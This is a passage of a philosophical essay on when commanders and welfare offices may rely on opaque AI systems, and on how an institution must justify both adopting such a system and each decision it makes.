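Wood and Rebera focus mostly on the earlier decision of whether to use the system at all. They say a commander needs at least a minimal understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious those could be. She should not use it if she lacks this understanding, and should restrict when and where it operates if she knows a little. Their default is to leave an opaque system off unless it clearly improves matters.

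Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that runs out with tiredness and overload. A commander who can handle the present threats but expects more than she could manage might let a system intercept missiles so that she can think about everything else. They add that anyone who delegates in this way should have almost no judgement left by the end of the day, since otherwise she delegated too much. This seems a bad rule, because she would have nothing in reserve for a surprise, and an exhausted person is unlikely to notice when the system goes wrong. The argument from overload also transfers badly to a welfare office, because an office with too few staff is always overloaded and could use its own understaffing to justify the network.

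Wood and Rebera hope that experienced users will get to know an opaque system as a handler knows an animal, by picking up subtle signs of what it is about to do. A dog's handler quickly sees whether the dog has done what she expected, but a welfare official using an opaque system rarely learns whether the people she refused were entitled to the money. Years of experience may therefore make her more confident without making her more accurate. Her intuitions could improve if she regularly saw the results of appeals and of randomly chosen claims that a tribunal had decided afresh. After a major update to the system, she would have to start again, at least partly.

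### Justifying the system and justifying each decision

The welfare office has to justify both adopting its network and refusing a particular claim. Huang and Grote hold that the institution and its experts must show that the system is reliable and fair across the population, whereas a person who contests a decision must find what went wrong in her own case. Lazar allows an institution to meet the publicity requirement by explaining either its individual decisions or its system as a whole, and concentrates on systems. Huang and Grote attribute to Dishaw the opposing view that the justification must include the reasons for the particular decision.

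A good case for adopting the system doesn't justify every decision it makes. Suppose the network decides 50,000 claims a year and gets 98% right, while officials used to get 96% right. Adopting it cuts wrong decisions from 2,000 to 1,000 a year, which may well justify the change. But a disabled man whose valid claim is among the 1,000 still has a right to the benefit, and telling him that officials made more mistakes doesn't answer his complaint. The office adopted the network knowing that some valid claims would be rejected, and it owes him a practical way to get the decision corrected.

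A system can be unfair even if there are good reasons for every decision. Suppose a network selects 1,000 benefit recipients for audit, all from one poor district, and the auditors find that every one of them was overpaid. The benefits office can justify each demand for repayment with ordinary evidence, and none of the 1,000 would find a mistake in their file. Only figures for the whole system would show that people in other districts had also been overpaid but not audited.

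The remedy for the woman whose claim the network correctly refused depends on what the office did wrong. If the office was entitled to use the network but failed to give reasons, it owes her the reasons and perhaps an apology for the wasted year. If it had no right to use the network, it should have someone with the proper authority decide her claim again. That person would also refuse it, but could tell her which condition she didn't meet.
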